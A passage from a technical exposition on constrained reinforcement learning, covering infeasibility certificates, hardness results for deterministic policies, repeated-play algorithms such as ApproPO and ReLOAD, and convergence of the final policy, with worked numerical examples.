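A feasible policy and weights that give every policy a negative combined return can't both exist, because a weighted average of non-negative returns is non-negative. If no policy is feasible, then $v<0$, and the minimising weights give every policy a combined return of at most $v$. Such weights are called an infeasibility certificate. They define a hyperplane that separates the achievable return vectors from the vectors with no negative entry.

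In the three-action example, the margin on objective $j$ is $p_j-c$, so the combined return is $w_1p_1+w_2p_2+w_3p_3-c$. The best response always takes the action with the largest weight and gets $\max_j w_j-c$. At $c=0.4$, equal weights give $\tfrac13-\tfrac25=-\tfrac1{15}$, which is the value of the game, and no weights give less. A certificate doesn't have to be optimal, so the weights $(0.39, 0.31, 0.30)$, which give $-0.01$, also prove that no policy is feasible. The weights $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ are not a certificate because they give $0.1$, which is positive. At $c=1/3$ the problem is feasible, and no certificate exists because the largest weight is always at least $c$.

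Checking a certificate takes only arithmetic if it comes with a number $u(s)$ for each state such that

$$u(s)\ \ge\ r_w(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,u(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s\beta(s)\,u(s)<0.$$

This follows from multiplying the inequality at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$ and summing the expected values over all steps under any policy. The terms in $u$ cancel except for the first, so the policy's combined return is at most $\sum_s\beta(s)u(s)$. Setting $u(s)$ to the optimal return of the weighted problem from state $s$ always satisfies the inequalities. In the three-action example with $c=0.4$ and equal weights, every action has a combined reward of $-1/30$, and $u=-1/15$ satisfies the inequalities with equality.

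The weights also give a lower bound on how far the thresholds must be lowered to make the problem feasible. Suppose a certificate shows that every policy's combined return is at most $-g$. Lowering each threshold by $d_j$ raises every policy's combined return by $\sum_jw_jd_j$, so the problem stays infeasible unless this sum reaches $g$. For $c=0.4$ and equal weights, the reductions must total at least $0.2$. Dropping the constraint on an objective with zero weight would leave the problem infeasible.

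When the problem is feasible, the optimal weights are less informative because their best responses usually include policies that violate constraints. The certificate must also be valid for the type of return being used, and long-run averages need different flow equations. If there is also a reward to maximise, Lagrange multipliers serve as the weights.

### Two actions without a coin

The argument needs randomised policies, as the two-by-two table shows. Action 1 gives rewards $(1,-1)$, action 2 gives $(-1,1)$, and the only feasible stationary policy is to choose between them with a fair coin. At $\gamma=1/2$, the two deterministic stationary policies return $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, so an agent limited to them has a worst return of $-2$. Yet no weights prove that this agent's problem is infeasible, because equal weights give both policies a combined return of zero and any others give one of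 them a positive return.

Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. At $\gamma=1/2$, the earlier policy that takes action 1 once and action 2 forever after returns zero on both objectives. At $\gamma=0.4$, no deterministic policy does, even with memory. The first step contributes 1 or $-1$ to objective 1, and all later steps together contribute at most $0.4+0.16+\dots=2/3$ in the opposite direction, so one objective always falls short by at least $1/3$. A deterministic policy with memory can return exactly zero on both objectives only when $\gamma\ge 1/2$. The later steps can then cancel the first if the agent always chooses the action that moves the running total back towards zero.

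Below the line, one random choice is enough. If the agent at $\gamma=0.4$ takes action 1 at the first step with probability $5/6$ and action 2 at every later step, its expected return on objective 1 is $\tfrac56-\tfrac16-\tfrac23=0$. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* shows that if a constrained maximisation problem has a feasible policy, it has an optimal policy of this type. That policy is stationary and deterministic after some step, and before then randomisation adds at most $M$ actions in total. A randomised stationary policy such as the fair coin may have to keep randomising forever.

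### Restricted policy classes

Unlike the equivalence proved in the previous section, the minimax theorem depends on a convex set of returns. For a general class $\Pi$, only an inequality remains:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\min_j V_j(\pi)\ \le\ \min_w\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_jw_jV_j(\pi).$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the weights still prove that no policy in the class is feasible. If it is non-negative, they show only that some lottery over policies in the class is feasible. The class may then contain no feasible policy, with no weights that prove this.

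This can happen even when every policy in the class may randomise. Suppose a neural network receives the same input at two successive steps, so it goes right with the same probability $p$ both times. One reward function returns 1 for going right twice, another returns 1 for going left twice, and both thresholds are $0.4$. The expected returns are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. The smaller is at most $1/4$, so no such network is feasible, and the max-min value is $0.25 - 0.4 = -0.15$. But for any weights, the agent can go the same way twice and collect the larger weight, which is at least $1/2$. The lowest bound that weights can give is therefore $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and only a negative bound would prove that no network is feasible. Tossing a fair coin once to choose between "always right" and "always left" gives an expected return of $1/2$ on both rewards and is feasible, because the agent then goes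 the same way at both steps.

When the policy is parameterised, for example by a large network, gradient methods can be expected to find only a local optimum, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A certificate requires an upper bound on the combined return of every policy, but a trained network gives only a lower bound on the highest achievable combined return. Failing to train a policy with a non-negative combined return therefore does not prove that none exists.

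### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

A designer may have good reasons to avoid randomisation. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees. Pseudorandom numbers would make the outcome reproducible but no easier to justify. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, imagines a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

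Without randomisation, however, the feasibility problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Eugene Feinberg proved hardness for constrained maximisation in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a directed graph that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is a classic hard problem. A version of the construction for the feasibility problem, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, goes as follows:

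1. Make each of the $N$ vertices a state and each outgoing edge an action that moves the agent along that edge with certainty.
2. Start at some vertex $s_0$, pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves $s_0$ and nothing otherwise, and set $\gamma=1/2$.
3. Require a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, using one constraint on the reward and one on its negative.

A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a vertex by the same edge. If the agent comes back to $s_0$ after $m$ steps, it repeats that loop forever and its return is $1+\gamma^m+\gamma^{2m}+\dots=1/(1-\gamma^m)$. If it never comes back, the return is 1. With four vertices and $\gamma=1/2$, loops of two, three and four steps give returns of $4/3$, $8/7$ and $16/15$. The loop can't repeat a vertex, because the agent would then be trapped in a smaller loop that misses $s_0$. A return of $16/15$ therefore means the agent visits all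 four vertices. Deciding whether a feasible policy exists is the same as deciding whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

An agent that may randomise can reach the target without such a cycle. If the graph allows both a loop through two nodes and a route that never returns to the start, choosing the loop with probability $1/5$ and the route otherwise gives an expected return of $\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac43+\tfrac45\cdot 1=\tfrac{16}{15}$. This mixture is feasible for the linear program, but solving the graph problem requires a corner of the polytope that corresponds to a Hamiltonian cycle. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* adds constraints that remove many of the other corners, then searches for these with a random walk.

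The construction also fails for policies with memory, which could return to $s_0$ every four steps by visiting one vertex twice and leaving out another. But the general problem is still hard with memory. Suppose the rewards in the two-action table vary, so that at step $h$ action 1 gives $(a_h,-a_h)$ and action 2 gives $(-a_h,a_h)$, with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. A deterministic policy is feasible only if it splits the numbers $a_h$ into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

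Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, reduce the search for a deterministic stationary policy to mixed integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, with one "yes" per state, can restrict the occupancy measure to a single action in each state. The computation is long in the worst case.

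### Different discount factors

Everything so far assumes that all objectives share one discount factor. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) mentions applications with several time scales, such as production, where the discount factors may differ. A policy then has a different occupancy measure for each discount factor, and a stationary policy that matches one of these measures may not match the others.

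Suppose that in the earlier two-action table, objective 1 counts only the first step ($\gamma=0$) and objective 2 has $\gamma=3/4$. Taking action 1 once and action 2 forever after returns 1 on objective 1 and $-1+3=2$ on objective 2. A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability $p$ returns $2p-1$ and $4(1-2p)$, at least one of which is zero or less. If both thresholds are $1/2$, the first policy meets them but no stationary policy does. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that stationary policies can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount even when the only task is to maximise a sum of rewards with different discount factors.

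Finding a feasible stationary policy also becomes NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* quotes Feinberg's theorem to this effect for processes with $N$ states and $2N-1$ constraints with distinct discount factors. An argument based on the graph construction shows how so many discount factors can rule out randomisation. Under a stationary policy, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, of degree at most $N-1$ and $N$. Setting it equal to $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ and clearing the denominators gives a polynomial equation of degree at most $2N-1$, which always holds at $\gamma=0$. If it also holds at $2N-1$ other discount factors, it has $2N$ solutions, more than its degree allows, so it must hold for every $\gamma$. The agent must then return to $s_0$ after exactly $N$ steps every time, which a stationary policy can do only along Hamiltonian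 cycles.

When the rewards have different discount factors and policies are unrestricted, it is still true that either a feasible policy exists or some weights prove that none does, because randomising between policies makes the set of returns convex. But the weighted problem no longer has a single discount factor, as an ordinary decision process does, and its best response may have to change over time. The 1995 paper proves that a feasible constrained problem of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary after some step, and it gives a linear programming method for approximate solutions. It is plausible that the policy eventually becomes stationary, because rewards with smaller discount factors fade faster and the agent's late choices then depend on those with the largest.

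### Approximate deterministic policies

Exact feasibility is hard for deterministic policies, but a small tolerance can make the problem tractable. McMahan's 2024 algorithm maximises a reward over a fixed number of steps $H$ under one constraint, and it extends to discounted problems. It searches for the policy that uses the least budget while its value meets a given demand. The agent keeps track of the remaining demand. At each step it picks an action and assigns a demand to every possible next state, so that the current reward plus the expected future demand covers the present demand. Choosing these demands is as hard as the knapsack problem, so the algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the running total. Rounding down may lose some value but never makes the policy exceed the budget. If the problem is feasible, the resulting policy meets the constraint exactly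 and has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best deterministic one. Otherwise the algorithm correctly reports that no deterministic policy is feasible. The running time grows as $H^7S^5A/\varepsilon^3$ for rewards of bounded size.

In a feasibility problem with two objectives, one objective can serve as the reward. If some deterministic policy meets both constraints, the algorithm finds a deterministic policy that satisfies one exactly and violates the other by at most $\varepsilon$. If the returned policy has a larger violation, no deterministic policy meets both.

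*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the approach to several constraints by letting the agent carry a budget for each. The algorithm rounds costs up and relaxes the budget checks to allow for the rounding. It either returns a policy that has at least the value of the best feasible deterministic policy and exceeds each budget by at most $\varepsilon$, or correctly reports infeasibility. In the two-action example at $\gamma=0.4$, every deterministic policy violates a constraint by at least $1/3$, so the algorithm must report infeasibility if $\varepsilon<1/3$. With a larger $\varepsilon$, it may return a policy even though no deterministic policy is feasible.

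The running time rises steeply with the number of constraints $m$, growing as $H^{6m+1}S^{4m+2}A/\varepsilon^{3m}$ for costs of bounded size. With three constraints, reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by a billion. McMahan also proves that some such growth is unavoidable, because even finding a policy that is feasible up to $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard if the number of constraints increases as a fixed power of the problem size.

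## Solving the game by repeated play

The linear program from the previous section requires known transition probabilities and has one unknown for every state-action pair. An agent that learns by trial and error in a large environment does not know the probabilities, and there are too many pairs to solve for. It can, however, use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise a single reward. Even if that reward combines the objectives using the optimal weights, the resulting policy may violate the constraints.

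### Why optimal weights are not enough

In the three-action example with $c=0.3$, equal weights are optimal and give every action a combined reward of $1/60$. Every policy then has a combined return of $1/30$, which is the value of the game. Training on this combined reward therefore doesn't favor the even split over "always action 1", which returns $0.7$ on objective 1 and $-0.3$ on the other two. Changing the weights slightly to break the tie doesn't help. At $(0.34, 0.33, 0.33)$, for example, "always action 1" is the only best response. No weights make a feasible policy the only best response, because some deterministic stationary policy is always a best response, and all deterministic stationary policies are infeasible here.

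Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the mistake with the earlier example of rock, paper and scissors. Any strategy breaks even against a uniformly random opponent, so knowing that Bob plays this way doesn't help Alice choose a strategy. If she settles on rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every time. She needs a strategy that leaves Bob nothing to gain by switching. Similarly, a policy solves the constrained problem only if it is a best response to the optimal weights and the opponent couldn't lower its return by changing the weights. When the solution has to randomise, the best responses include infinitely many other policies, and a solver may return any of them.

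Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues call this the "scalarization fallacy" in *ReLOAD* (2023). They note one exception, which occurs when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest achievable return. One reward then dominates, and ordinary training on that reward gives nearly the right policy.

### Regret and best responses

The remedy is to keep changing the weights and to keep every policy found along the way. Each round $t$ has three steps:

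1. The opponent sets weights $w_t$, which are equal in the first round.
2. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the solver, finds a policy $\pi_t$ whose combined return under $w_t$ is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the best possible.
3. The agent runs $\pi_t$ to measure its return on each objective, and the opponent moves weight towards the objectives with low returns.

After $T$ rounds, the output is the mixed policy $\bar\mu$, which draws one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ with equal probability.

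The opponent's rule for step 3 has to keep its regret low. Regret is the difference between what the opponent paid over all rounds and what it would have paid by sticking to the single objective that turned out best for it:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j w_{t,j}V_j(\pi_t)\;-\;\min_j\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_j(\pi_t).$$

A rule is "no-regret" if $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever policies the solver returns.

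This is enough to bound the error of the mixture. Its return on objective $j$ is the average of $V_j(\pi_t)$ over the rounds, so dividing the definition of regret by $T$ gives

$$\min_j V_j(\bar\mu)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j w_{t,j}V_j(\pi_t)-\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

By the minimax theorem, the best combined return is at least $v$ for any weights. The solver misses it by at most $\varepsilon_0$, so the combined return in every round is at least $v-\varepsilon_0$. Therefore

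$$\min_j V_j(\bar\mu)\ \ge\ v-\frac{R_T}{T}-\varepsilon_0.$$

The mixture's error is at most the average regret plus the solver error, so the mixture is feasible if the slack is at least that large. The averaged weights also approach a solution for the opponent, since the best combined return under them is at most $v+R_T/T+\varepsilon_0$. When $v<0$ and the average regret and solver error are small enough, the averaged weights are an infeasibility certificate.

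### Four rounds by hand

One well-known family of no-regret rules, multiplicative weights, shrinks the weight of an objective by a factor that depends on its return and then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the three-action example, taking action $j$ gives objective $j$ a return that is 1 higher than the others. Suppose the opponent halves weight $j$ whenever the solver returns "always action $j$". With $c=0.3$ and ties broken in favour of the lower number, the first rounds are:

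| Round | Weights | Solver's action | Combined return | Shares of actions in the mixture | Worst return of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.033 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.3 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 2 | 0.1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −0.3 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 3 | 0.2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.033 |
| 4 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.033 | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | −0.05 |

After three rounds the mixture solves the game exactly. The fourth round makes it infeasible again, but each later round changes the mixture less. From round 18 on, the mixture is always feasible, even though no individual policy ever is.

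The opponent's losses in the first three rounds add up to $\tfrac1{30}+\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac15=\tfrac13$. If it had chosen any single objective throughout, it would have lost $0.7-0.3-0.3=0.1$. The average regret is about $0.078$, so the bound guarantees only that the worst return is at least $-0.044$, while the actual value is $0.033$. Since the weights repeat every three rounds, the average regret never falls far below this level. For it to vanish, the opponent has to make smaller changes to the weights the longer the game lasts.

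At $c=0.4$ the weights and actions are the same, but the equal weights of round 1 are already the infeasibility certificate from the previous section. The average of the first three rounds' weights, about $(0.26, 0.33, 0.41)$, is not a certificate, because its best combined return is $0.01$. Checking every round's weights as well as their average is therefore worthwhile.

Another no-regret rule is online gradient descent, which shifts the weights by a small step against the measured returns and then moves to the nearest valid weights. Its regret is at most $DG\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two valid choices of weights and $G$ is the largest length of the vector of returns. For weights that sum to one, $D=\sqrt2$, and in this example $G\approx0.82$. The bound guarantees an average regret below the slack of $1/30$ after about 1,200 rounds, each with its own training run.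 The halving rule needed 18, so the worst-case bound is a poor guide to the number of rounds needed in this example.

### ApproPO

Miryoosefi and colleagues base their algorithm, ApproPO ("approachability-based policy optimization"), on this scheme, which they credit to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. As described earlier, the algorithm aims to minimize the Euclidean distance between the vector of returns and a convex target set $\mathcal C$.

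The basic version assumes that $\mathcal C$ is a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. The vectors with no negative entry form such a cone. The polar cone $\mathcal C^\circ$ consists of all vectors $\lambda$ with $\lambda\cdot x\le0$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal C$. In this case, they are the vectors with no positive entry. The distance from any vector $z$ to $\mathcal C$ is then

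$$\operatorname{dist}(z,\mathcal C)=\max\{\lambda\cdot z:\ \lambda\in\mathcal C^\circ,\ \lVert\lambda\rVert\le1\}.$$

For example, "always action 1" has returns $(0.7,-0.3,-0.3)$ at $c=0.3$. The nearest vector without negative entries is $(0.7,0,0)$, at a distance of $0.3\sqrt2\approx0.42$, and the maximum is at $\lambda\approx(0,-0.71,-0.71)$.

The opponent picks $\lambda$, and the solver maximises the single reward $-\lambda\cdot r$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards. Apart from sign and scale, $\lambda$ serves as the weights. After each round, the opponent adds $\eta\hat z_t$ to $\lambda_t$, where $\hat z_t$ is the estimated return vector and $\eta$ is a step size. To bring the result back into the permitted set, the opponent subtracts the nearest point of $\mathcal C$ and, if what remains is longer than one, shrinks it to length one. Starting from $\lambda=0$ with $\eta=0.1$, the returns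 above give $(0.07,-0.03,-0.03)$, and subtracting $(0.07,0,0)$ leaves $(0,-0.03,-0.03)$. The next reward therefore favours actions 2 and 3.

ApproPO needs three subroutines, which Miryoosefi and colleagues call oracles. One finds a policy within $\varepsilon_0$ of the best combined return, one estimates a policy's return vector to within $\varepsilon_1$, and one finds the nearest point of $\mathcal C$. If no vector of one-step rewards is longer than $B$, the distance of the final mixture from $\mathcal C$ exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

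$$\left(\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1\right)\frac1{\sqrt T}+\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1.$$

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term, but more rounds do not reduce the errors from the solver and the estimates. The published proof makes a small error by assuming that any two of the opponent's vectors are at most 1 apart, since $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ are $\sqrt2$ apart. The bound still holds if the algorithm starts from $\lambda=0$, because only the distance from the starting vector matters and no permitted vector is longer than 1. Other starting points can increase the first term by a constant factor.

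If the designer only wants a feasible policy, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a policy with a combined return of at least $-\varepsilon_0$. A feasible problem has a policy with a non-negative combined return whatever $\lambda$ the opponent picks. An estimated return below $-(\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1)$ therefore proves that the problem is infeasible, as long as the oracles are as accurate as assumed. In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues declare a problem "empirically infeasible" when training takes too long without reaching a non-negative return, although the solver may have missed a feasible policy.

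For a bounded convex set that isn't a cone, they append a constant $\kappa$ to every return vector and every vector in the set, and use the cone through the extended set as the target. If $\kappa$ is the length of the longest vector in the original set divided by $\sqrt{2\delta}$, the distance to the original set is at most $1+\delta$ times the distance to the cone. At $\delta=0.02$, $\kappa$ is five times that length. A smaller $\delta$ requires a larger $\kappa$, which raises the first error term.

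ApproPO also saves training time by storing each policy with its estimated returns. When $\lambda$ changes, computing a stored policy's new combined return takes only one inner product. If that return is high enough, the round needs no training. Otherwise, training starts from the best stored policy.

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO against RCPO, a method that adjusts Lagrange multipliers while it trains a single policy. In their grid world, a rover starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right without hitting a rock, and each action has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. Both methods used the same policy-gradient algorithm. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the 0.2 limit on crash probability and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 steps in the environment. It did so with or without an extra constraint on how evenly the rover spreads its visits. RCPO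 can't enforce that constraint. The vector $\lambda$ had 2 entries without the constraint and 66 with it, while the policy network had 8,704 parameters, so updating $\lambda$ took little computation.

The comparison slightly favors ApproPO on reward. ApproPO's reward threshold of $-0.17$ was just below what RCPO had achieved, so it started with a target known to be achievable, while RCPO had to find how much reward was possible.

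### Learning from experts and from old data

Schapire had used the game before, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), written with Umar Syed. There, an agent observes an expert and knows only that the expert's reward is a weighted combination of known features. The agent picks a mixed policy and the opponent picks the weights. Each objective is the agent's return on one feature minus the expert's. Copying the expert gives zero on every objective, so the value of the game is never negative. If the value is positive, the agent can outperform the expert whatever the true weights are.

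*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), by Hoang Le, Cameron Voloshin and Yisong Yue, uses a similar game to learn from a fixed set of past data. This helps when an agent can't safely try a new policy in every round.

### Too many constraints to list

Multiplicative weights need one number per objective, which becomes impractical when there are very many objectives. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks such as distributing disaster relief, where each state represents people who belong to several demographic groups, and every group should receive at least some minimum reward. With $d$ ways of dividing people in two, there are $2^d$ intersections, over a billion for $d=30$.

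The opponent looks for one badly served group at a time instead of storing a weight for each group. It adds up the rewards collected so far in each state, adds random noise to avoid becoming predictable, and uses an optimisation algorithm to find the group with the lowest total. In a process with a modest number of states, the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of states and with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is proportional to $d$. A similar result holds for large state spaces if there is a small set of states such that any two groups differ on at least one of them. The result depends on an efficient algorithm for finding the worst-off group.

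The experiment uses a simpler method, fictitious play, in which each side best-responds to the average of the other side's past choices. It eventually converges, but takes exponentially long in the worst case. On a small network with three groups of nodes, the best unconstrained policy moves to a well-connected node and stays there for a reward of 0.3 per step. When every group had to receive at least 0.04 per step on average, the mixed policy met all three constraints after a few rounds. With only three groups, the experiment doesn't test the method on as many constraints as it was designed for.

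### A warehouse simulation

Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, study a larger application in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*. Warehouse staff and robots move items between containers, called totes, to empty some of them for new stock. The agent decides which totes to send to which stations. It maximises the number of totes emptied per hour under four constraints: a limit on large totes on the floor, a minimum ratio of totes being emptied to totes being filled, and separate capacity limits for human and robot stations.

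In each round, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) trains for 30 episodes of ten simulated days. The opponent then adjusts four Lagrange multipliers by online gradient descent. The results below compare the policy from a single round with random actions and with a policy trained on throughput alone. A negative margin means the policy violates a constraint.

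| | Single policy from repeated play | Random actions | Throughput only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totes emptied per hour | 20.52 | 9.19 | 61.81 |
| Margin, large totes | 362.62 | 359.15 | 370.62 |
| Margin, ratio | 10.81 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Margin, human capacity | 83.21 | −32.99 | −563.23 |
| Margin, robot capacity | 258.23 | 571.01 | 743.68 |

The guarantee applies only to the mixture, yet across 20 random seeds Sengupta and colleagues regularly found single policies that met all four constraints. Such policies are easier to deploy than a random choice among many networks. The results don't show how good such a policy is among feasible ones, because the throughput of 61.81 was possible only by far exceeding the capacity of the human stations, and the study includes no other constrained method for comparison.

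Repeated play may not produce any single policy that satisfies the constraints, because the violations of different policies can cancel out in the average. Sengupta and colleagues describe an agent that should stay in a safe middle region. Mixing a policy that always strays left with one that always strays right can satisfy the constraints on average, even though both policies are dangerous.

They try to rule this out by replacing each constraint violation with its positive part, so that a surplus counts as zero. However, they apply this to the average over the mixture, so the same mixtures remain feasible. According to their theorem, the best single round scores nearly as well as the optimum, where the score is throughput minus a penalty for the largest violation. The shortfall includes a "Jensen gap", the difference between the mixture's score and the average score of the rounds. This gap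 is large exactly when violations cancel. Suppose the rounds in the three-action example return "always action 1", "always action 2" and "always action 3". Each violates two constraints by 0.3 and the even mixture violates none, so the gap is 0.3 times the penalty factor.

Eaton and colleagues suggest taking the positive part too. If the designer takes it for each policy before averaging, a mixture is feasible only if every policy in it is. This makes the learning problem harder, because the combined score is no longer linear in the occupancy measure and the solver must solve several ordinary training problems to find one best response.

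### Turning a mixture into one policy

The previous section showed that some stationary policy has the same discounted returns as any given mixture. To find it, let $x_t(s)$ be the discounted share of time that $\pi_t$ spends in state $s$. Averaging the occupancy measures of all rounds and dividing by the state shares gives

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t x_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)}{\sum_t x_t(s)}.$$

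Each policy's action probabilities are therefore weighted in proportion to how often that policy visits the state. Weighting all policies equally in every state is a mistake, as the earlier example of two crash-free policies showed.

In a large environment, a designer can approximate this policy by imitation. The agent runs the mixture many times and records every state-action pair, weighting a pair at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$. A new network then learns to predict the action from the state. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its predictions approach the probabilities in the formula. Any remaining error changes the returns, so the designer has to measure them again.

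The single policy's return may also vary less from run to run. In the three-action example, the even mixture's return on each reward function has a standard deviation of about 0.47. The stationary policy that chooses evenly at every step has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.27.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't work either, because different parameters can represent the same behaviour. Suppose a network has two parameters and uses their product to choose between two actions, with a product of 4 giving the first action a probability of 98%. The parameters $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ then describe the same policy, but their average, $(0,0)$, gives each action a probability of 50%. In a two-state task, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the average converged when they stored the policy as a table, but the average of network parameters did not.

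### Making the last policy converge

Many practitioners keep only the last policy. In the hand-worked example, that policy would always be infeasible, however long the game lasted. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its body below a set height. In individual runs, the walker swung between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied the limit but didn't move it forward. When they averaged the learning curves of several runs, the swings were no longer visible and training looked stable.

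The simplest game with this behaviour has the payoff $xy$, where one player picks $x$ to make it small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The solution is $(0,0)$. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, $x$ becomes $x-\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y+\eta x$. The squared distance from the solution is then

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so the players spiral outwards for any positive step size.

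ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, uses "optimistic" gradients, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. This extrapolates the other player's latest move and bends the path inwards. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.5$, ordinary steps end about 1.75 from the solution after five rounds, and optimistic steps about 0.76. Both players have to be optimistic, since an optimistic player against an ordinary one can still cycle. Changing only the multiplier updates is therefore not enough, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm has to change too. With neural networks, the agent also has to keep a copy of the previous value network to compute both gradients from the same data.

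On five simulated robot tasks chosen because they cause oscillation, ReLOAD scored higher at the end of training than the comparison methods, including one that fixed the multipliers at their averages from earlier runs. In one task, the walker robot learned to move forward on its knees. The convergence proof applies to occupancy measures, where the game is linear in each player's choice, and doesn't extend to neural-network policies.

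Regularisation is another way to stop the swings. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step, where entropy measures how evenly they are spread. In the three-action example, the best response then chooses action $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{w_j/(2\tau)}$. At equal weights this is the even split, so the tie that made fixed weights fail no longer occurs. If the bonus is large enough, a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the policy. At weights $(0.34,0.33,0.33)$ and $\tau=0.1$, the best response is about $(0.345, 0.328, 0.328)$, which is feasible at $c=0.3$. At $\tau=0.01$, it is about $(0.45, 0.27, 0.27)$, which is not feasible. However, a larger bonus pulls the policy towards even choices even where the constraints require uneven ones.

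Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove convergence rates for such methods in constrained maximisation. Their slower-moving version, dual descent, solves the entropy-regularised problem accurately before each change to the multipliers. With a further penalty on large multipliers, the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed for the final policy to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A practical algorithm would take only a few policy steps, $K$, between changes. If it starts from a good policy, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ becomes $2+3/2^K$, which is 3.5 for one step and 2.375 for three.

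Most earlier guarantees for the last policy assumed that a run could start in any state, which is false for many tasks. Lu and colleagues don't need this assumption. They compare their method with others that also avoid it. One of these, from 2024, has a bound that grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ and covers only a fixed number of steps. Another, ReLOAD, has no stated rate. Increasing the accuracy tenfold multiplies the 2024 method's bound by ten billion, and the bound for the single-step version of Lu and colleagues' method by about 3,200.

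### Adding the multipliers to the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Miguel Calvo-Fullana, Santiago Paternain and colleagues, uses the swings instead of suppressing them. It adds the current Lagrange multipliers to the state that the agent observes. As Eaton and colleagues summarise it, training combines a solver for the weighted reward with online gradient descent on the multipliers. The agent learns how to act under any multipliers, and the multipliers keep changing while it acts, rising for constraints it has recently violated. A single run therefore passes through the different behaviours that a mixed policy would spread over separate runs.

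Suppose an agent in the three-action example has learned to take the action with the largest weight, and the halving rule halves an action's weight each time the agent takes it. The agent then cycles through actions 1, 2 and 3, so each gets exactly a third of the steps, without randomising or storing old policies. This satisfies constraints on long-run averages. With $\gamma=1/2$, however, the early steps count most, and the discounted returns before subtracting the threshold are $4/7$, $2/7$ and $1/7$. Two of them are below $0.3$, and changing the order of the actions can't fix this, since no deterministic policy can bring all three above $1/4$.

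## Q-learning for the game, and why a state-by-state maximin can fail

Repeated play requires a new training run in every round. Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a method meant to solve the game in a single run, and later developed it with Bai and Aggarwal. The method extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a table of returns from experience. The extension is sound when there is only one state, but with several states it can settle on a policy that violates the constraints even though a feasible policy exists.

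In ordinary Q-learning, the entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s_+$, it shifts this entry a little towards $r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_+,a')$. This works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on where the run started or on which other states the agent might have reached.

### One table entry per objective

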